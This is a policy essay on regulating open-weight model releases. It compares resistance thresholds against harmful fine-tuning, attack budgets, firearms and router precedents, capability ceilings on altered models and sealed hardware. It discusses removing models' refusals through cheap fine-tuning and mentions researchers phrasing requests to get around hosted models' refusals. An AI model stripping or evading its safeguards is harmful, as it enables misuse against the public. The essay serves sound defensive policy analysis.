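A model that failed the test could no longer be openly released, and users would lose a great deal. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the benefits of open release. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote it jointly with the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes its own weights and so has an interest in open release. Some of the benefits depend on altering the model, for example to adapt it to a language with few speakers online or to a specialised profession. Others need only a local copy, as when an organisation must keep sensitive data on its own premises or has no reliable internet connection. Researchers who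 study how models work internally need to read the weights, but mostly don't need to distribute altered ones.

Under a condition against alteration, users would lose every kind of benefit, because no developer can yet publish weights that meet the condition. If developers could, users would lose only the first kind.

### Surviving a stated budget

The drafters could instead say how much resistance is enough: "after any modification within [budget], the item's score on [hazard test] does not exceed [limit]". Rosati and other researchers worked out what such a requirement involves in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). Let f(t) be a model's harmfulness after t steps of harmful training, and φ the highest level the defender will accept. The paper separates two degrees of resistance:

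strong resistance: f(t) ≤ φ for every t

weak resistance: f(t) ≤ φ until the attacker has taken at least T steps

Resistance to harmful fine-tuning is strong if it holds however long the attacker trains, and weak if the attack only takes more resources than a given attacker has. Current methods offer weak resistance at best. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, for example, a defence called BECON slowed harmful fine-tuning without preventing it, and increasing the resistance clearly reduced the model's overall performance.

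A successful defence needs more than resistance. The protected model must work about as well as before on harmless tasks, and the protection must hold against harmful examples that the developer never saw, ideally including other kinds of harm. An optional condition, trainability, is that users can still fine-tune the model for harmless work in about the same number of steps as before.

The paper recommends setting φ to the safety-trained model's harmfulness before any attack. That suits research, but a regulator would need a fixed limit, because otherwise a model that was already harmful on release could pass as long as attacks made it no worse.

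The budget is harder to write. Training steps are a poor unit, since thousands may cost only tens of dollars. A workable text would probably set separate limits on computing, data and skill, for instance 1,000 dollars of rented chips, 10,000 examples and a month's work by a trained engineer. Someone who bought a dataset for 100,000 dollars would then exceed the budget, even if the training cost only 50 dollars.

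An examiner can only try attacks and see whether any succeeds. Suppose 5 percent of the possible configurations of an attack would break the model, and the examiner picks configurations at random. The chance of missing them all in N attempts is

(1 − 0.05)ᴺ

which is about 36 percent for 20 attempts and 5 percent for 60. Users can keep trying after the examiner has stopped, and one success is enough if somebody shares the result. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) adds that the attacker chooses how long to train after the developer has fixed the defence and released the model. The paper recalls that conclusions about two published defences, one of them TAR, changed when other researchers altered such details as the random starting point or the prompt format.

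With a budget of 1,000 dollars, the small model fails immediately, because 64 examples were enough to modify models like it. The filtered model might pass. Similar models withstood about 100 dollars of chip time in their inventors' tests but did worse in another team's, and nobody has published results for ten times that amount.

The large model could pass because the attacker ran out of money before finishing, even though its refusals were no stronger than the small model's. Renting enough chips to run Kimi K3, a model of about that size, cost 64 dollars an hour at one company, so 1,000 dollars would last less than 16 hours. Tse and colleagues regard this expense as a real barrier, which concentrates the risk of misusing the largest models among well-resourced people. A regulator would worry most about those people.

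The drafters could set the budget as a share of the computing used to train the original model. At 0.1 percent, an attacker would have 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to use against the filtered model, nearly twice the attack that its real counterparts withstood. If the large model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the attacker would have 2 × 10²², or about 150,000 dollars of rented chips at the prices used earlier. The examiner would spend the same on every full attempt, so 20 attempts would cost about 3 million dollars.

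### How firearms law defines "readily"

Lawmakers have had to define ease in other fields. Under American law, a weapon that someone can "readily" convert to fire counts as a firearm. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) defined the word in 2022, and ATF's *§ 479.11 Meaning of terms* gives the definition. A process is ready if it is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", even if a quicker one exists. Eight factors then help to decide, and each has a counterpart for weights:

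| Factor | In the firearms rule | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long the process takes | Hours of training |
| Ease | How difficult it is | Failed attempts before one works |
| Expertise | Knowledge and skills required | Knowledge of machine learning and of the hazardous subject |
| Equipment | Tools required | Chips, bought or rented |
| Parts availability | Whether extra parts are needed, and how easily people can get them | Training data, and altered copies already online |
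| Expense | What it costs | Chips, data and labour |
| Scope | How far the object must change | How much of the model must change |
| Feasibility | Whether the process would damage the object | How much general ability the model keeps |

The list covers much that a dollar budget leaves out. The feasibility factor fits defences that aim to make harmful training ruin the model, and under parts availability an official could count the altered copies that volunteers share. But the definition doesn't rank the factors or give any figures, so two officials could reach different answers about the same model.

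The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) shows how judges handled the uncertainty. Manufacturers and others challenged ATF's rule that kits of gun parts could count as firearms. A person who had never seen one of the kits before finished it in 21 minutes, using common tools and public videos. The majority compared that kit with a starter gun (the kind that fires blanks at races), which the statute treats as a weapon, instead of going through the factors one by one. An unskilled person can convert a starter gun in under an hour, and the kit met the test because it took no more time, effort, expertise or specialised equipment than that.

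Seven of the nine justices agreed. But the challengers had argued that the rule could not apply to any kit, so the Court only had to find some kits that it covered. It admitted that other kits might be too incomplete, and compared drawing the line to deciding when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed.

A rule on weights could also use a yardstick, by naming a published model and decontrolling only models that are clearly harder to alter. The examiner would run the same attacks on both models, so differences in how laboratories count steps would mostly cancel out. The drafters would first need to find a suitable reference model. An ordinary open-weight model would set a very low standard, and researchers have not agreed on a hardened model to set a higher one.

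### Routers and the cost of a broad lock

American radio regulators have tried a requirement even closer to a modification condition. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted to require security features on equipment that uses the 5 GHz band, including many Wi-Fi routers. According to Channel Futures' *FCC Rules Endanger Open Source Wireless Router Firmware*, manufacturers had to ensure "that third parties are not able to reprogram the device" to operate outside its certified settings. The rule concerned only the radio, so owners could in principle change everything else.

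The guidance on applying the rule went further. In March 2015, the FCC asked manufacturers how they protected devices against the installation of third-party software such as DD-WRT, a free replacement for the software on many routers (prpl Foundation, 2015). FCC officials said that people should read the question in the context of the rules, and according to the security company Sophos, the agency later reassured owners that they could still tinker with their routers.

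At least one large manufacturer, TP-Link, locked its routers anyway. WIRED's *Way to Go, FCC. Now Manufacturers Are Locking Down Routers* reports that the company had begun to block free replacement software on new models, based on the transcript of a support chat in which a company representative blamed the FCC's requirements. Techdirt's *No, The FCC Is Not (Intentionally) Trying To Kill Third-Party Wi-Fi Router* explains that the narrow rule had such a broad effect because cheap routers put the radio and the main processor on one chip, so a manufacturer that locks one ends up locking the other. Owners lost a way to add features and, WIRED notes, to get security patches faster.

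A model's refusals are harder to separate from the rest of the model than a router's radio is from the rest of the router, because refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does. A developer who had to make refusals last could do so most easily by making the model learn more slowly from any further training. A hospital trying to fine-tune the model on its clinical notes would then face the same kind of obstacle as a router owner trying to change the router's software.

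A resistance threshold should therefore include the trainability condition. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls the condition optional because a defence can stop harmful training without it, but warns that people with harmless aims would then press for ways to undo the defence. If they found and shared one, malicious users could copy it.

### Judging the altered model

The drafters could also disregard safeguards entirely. The text would then read: "with its refusals removed, and after any further training or added tools within the means of a capable user, the item does not exceed [hazard ceiling]". An examiner would remove the refusals, train the model on specialist material, connect it to tools such as a web browser and measure what it could do. OpenAI ran a similar test on gpt-oss before releasing it.

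Where refusals are easy to remove, a resistance threshold with the same budget and limit gives the same result as the ceiling, because the worst attack within the budget already includes removing them. The results differ only if a developer finds a safeguard that survives every attack within the budget, which only the threshold would reward. Both would reward leaving dangerous material out of the training data, at least as long as putting it back was difficult.

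Suppose that after the examiner's best efforts, the small model gives 30 useful answers to 100 hazardous questions, the filtered model 12 and the large model 75. With a ceiling of 50, only the large model fails. But the examiner may not have found everything a model can do, so the drafters would need a margin. If later users might raise any score by 15 points, a model should pass only at 35 or below. The small model would still pass, by 5 points.

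Tse and colleagues argue for such a margin. Because a developer can't take back published weights, they recommend that tests before an open release should trigger extra precautions at lower levels of capability. A mistaken refusal to release is easier to correct, since a closed model can be opened later. They also weigh how well society could withstand the harm, which suggests that the ceiling for biology might rise as vaccines and disease surveillance improve.

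The ceiling is the test's weak point. Governments would have to agree which abilities are hazardous and how many useful answers are too many, and Tse and colleagues say that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. The result would also depend on the resources an examiner assumed "a capable user" had. An examiner who imagined a graduate student would pass more models than one who imagined OpenAI's well-funded attacker. And since the questions would test dangerous knowledge, the authority would have to keep them secret, which would make its decisions hard to challenge.

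### Sealing weights in hardware

The strictest version would require that "the weights are accessible only inside a device that runs them, and nobody can read or alter them without the supplier's authorisation". The device would keep the weights encrypted in storage and decrypt them only inside a protected chip. Officials would test its security, much as they might for a bank card whose cryptography the holder cannot access. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* mentions cryptographic locks that prevent unauthorised changes to the weights as a possible route to strong resistance.

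Cryptographic activation is the nearest precedent, but a leaked activation code unlocks few copies. Anyone who extracted the weights from one device could publish them. The device also would not stop users from phrasing requests to get around the model's refusals, as researchers reportedly did with Anthropic's hosted models.

All three releases could pass if sealed, but none would still be an open release. Users could not inspect or fine-tune the weights except through whatever service the supplier offered. The large model would be the easiest to seal, since relatively few organisations own servers that can run it. Sealing the small model would require putting a suitable chip in millions of laptops.

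*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the developer leaves most weights open for training and protects a small part that matters most for safety, for example by freezing or encrypting it. Users keep most of their freedom to adapt the model. However, the paper excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, on the ground that this requires much greater resources than ordinary fine-tuning. The exclusion is reasonable if the aim is to protect a well-meaning user's model from accidental damage. A regulator could not accept it without evidence of the resources required, because a malicious user would target the protected part.

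| Release | Note's words | 1,000-dollar budget | Ceiling on the altered model | Sealed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Fails | Fails | Passes narrowly | Passes, but no longer open |
| Filtered model | Fails | May pass | Passes | Passes, but no longer open |
| Large model | Fails | May pass, because of its size | Fails | Passes, but no longer open |

Only the ceiling separates the large model from the small one in the direction a regulator would want. The results in that column are based on invented scores, but a real large model would very probably outscore a real small one.

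### Choosing another model

All four versions assess one model at a time, whereas a malicious user can choose among all the models available. If cᵢ is the cost of reaching a hazardous capability by starting from model i, the user pays

cost = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Suppose a developer publishes a model whose safeguards withstand $100,000 worth of tampering, but an equally capable model is already online and anyone can remove its refusals for $200. A malicious user would spend the $200 on the existing model, so the new model's safeguards would not stop them. Tamper resistance therefore helps only up to the cost of removing the safeguards from the cheapest equivalent model.

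The calculation changes if the new model is better than anything already published. The cheapest equivalent might then be an older model with a million dollars of specialist training. If the new model's protection cost 100,000 dollars to defeat, that would be the price of the capability. Making the protection cost more than a million dollars to defeat would add nothing, because training the older model would be cheaper. Strong protection is therefore worth most on the most capable releases, and only until somebody publishes an unprotected rival, which Moonshot AI or another developer could do within months.

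Each developer can use the same reasoning as an excuse, arguing that its unprotected model adds little to what people can already download. The next developer can then point to that model. OpenAI's researchers recognized the danger of many small steps when they assessed gpt-oss. An international condition would apply to several developers at once, but China, where many of the strongest open-weight models come from, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

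Substitution also affects how much protection burdens ordinary users. If a hospital can't fine-tune a protected model, it will probably choose an unprotected one, perhaps older or less reliable, and developers who protect their weights will lose customers. Only a rule covering all comparable models would remove that disadvantage.

### Keeping a threshold up to date

A budget set today would buy a stronger attack every year. Assume that the price of a given amount of computing halves every two and a half years. An attack that costs 1,000 dollars at release then costs 250 dollars after five years and about 60 after ten. To keep the cost above B for L years, with prices halving every h years, a developer needs a safeguard that withstands

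B × 2^(L/h)

on the day of release. For 1,000 dollars and ten years, that is 16,000 dollars. The calculation leaves out better attack methods, which would shorten the safeguard's life further, and new collections of specialist data, which could shorten it suddenly. Writing the budget in operations instead of dollars would not help, because an ordinary user will be able to afford more operations too.

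Encryption and firearms controls both show that such limits become outdated. The 64-bit ceiling in the Cryptography Note lasted two years. According to the Supreme Court, when Congress wrote the firearms statute in 1968, most individuals could not afford the equipment to make a gun at home. Cheaper technology changed that, and police sent the government more than 19,000 untraceable home-made guns for tracing in 2021, up from about 1,600 in 2017. ATF then defined "readily" in 2022. That definition may not last either. *ATF Set to Introduce New Frames and Receivers Rule* (Crump, 2026), an article in a gun publication, reports that the agency was drafting a revision that would free some metal kits from regulation again.

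A fixed ceiling on the altered model has the opposite problem. As stronger models become freely available, it blocks releases that are no more capable than those models. The drafters could tie the ceiling to the best model already published, as the American control on weights did when it exempted weaker unpublished models. But if each release could exceed the previous best by 5 points, ten releases could raise the limit by 50. Letting the ceiling rise only after officials review actual misuse would avoid this, although they would have to collect the evidence.

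Tightening a rule later would do less for weights than for goods. When ATF widened its definition, it could require kit sellers to get licences from then on. A stricter test for weights would stop new releases that failed it, but weights already released would stay in circulation, so the first version of the rule would matter more than its amendments.

### Details on request

The Note's duty to give the authority details on request is its least discussed condition and may be the most useful one to borrow. For weights, the authority would need evidence that only the developer has, such as what the training data contained, which attacks the developer tried and how much capability the model regained under each. Once the weights were public, the authority could also run its own tests.

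*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends that researchers disclose the conditions under which their defences fail. This disclosure would also help attackers, and the paper warns that harmful datasets collected for testing could be misused if shared. Sending the results to an authority instead of publishing them would reduce both risks. It would also give developers a reason to run tampering tests, which most don't report doing.

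The timing would have to change so that the authority asks before release, because published weights stay public. The American 30-day wait for classifying some encryption products offers one model. ATF's *Definition of "Frame or Receiver" and Identification of Firearms* (2022) contains another, a voluntary procedure for asking the agency whether an item counts as a firearm before making or selling it.

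Thirty days would be enough for serious tests of a small model. The attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two chips, so an examiner with two chips could run it about 42 times. If 5 percent of configurations worked, those runs would have about a 12 percent chance of missing them all. For the large model, the examiner would need either a data centre and a much larger budget or the developer's own test results. The duty should probably fall only on the original developer and on companies that add a great deal of training, because thousands of volunteers publish altered copies and few could answer an official's questions.

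### Objections and replies

Supporters of restricting weights can use what *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls the vulnerability argument: "if its safety guards can easily be removed the model is fundamentally unsafe". Critics can reply that this is true only of a model that is dangerous without its guards. A small model without its refusals might produce rude text but be of little help to someone building a bomb. A limit on what the altered model can do meets this objection, because it does not restrict weak models. Tse and colleagues likewise limit their framework to models near the frontier, to avoid burdening everyone else.

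Critics also point to the people who would lose open models. Security teams can run one on their own machines to look for software flaws and respond to attacks, without depending on a few companies. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the additional risk of open release. Supporters of restriction can answer that vetted organisations could use hosted models instead. But Anthropic's customers lost access to two hosted models in June 2026, while a hospital or security team running its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept it.

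Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, question whether a government could even implement a ban on open-weight models. Stopping millions of people from copying files would be hopeless. A test before release would be more practical because it would bind the few organisations that can train a frontier model. It would still depend on governments agreeing, since a developer in a country that did not take part could publish freely.

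The two sides also disagree about how protection affects honest users. Critics can say that people who cannot alter a model cannot repair it, as router owners found when they lost the option of faster security patches. Supporters can reply that the hospital in the earlier example might weaken its model's refusals without noticing, and that a durable safeguard would prevent this. Both are right, because users need to be able to correct a model that gives wrong medical answers, but few of them need to be able to make it help with a weapon. A model that accepts the first change and resists the second could satisfy both sides, but current methods achieve this only partly and in small models.
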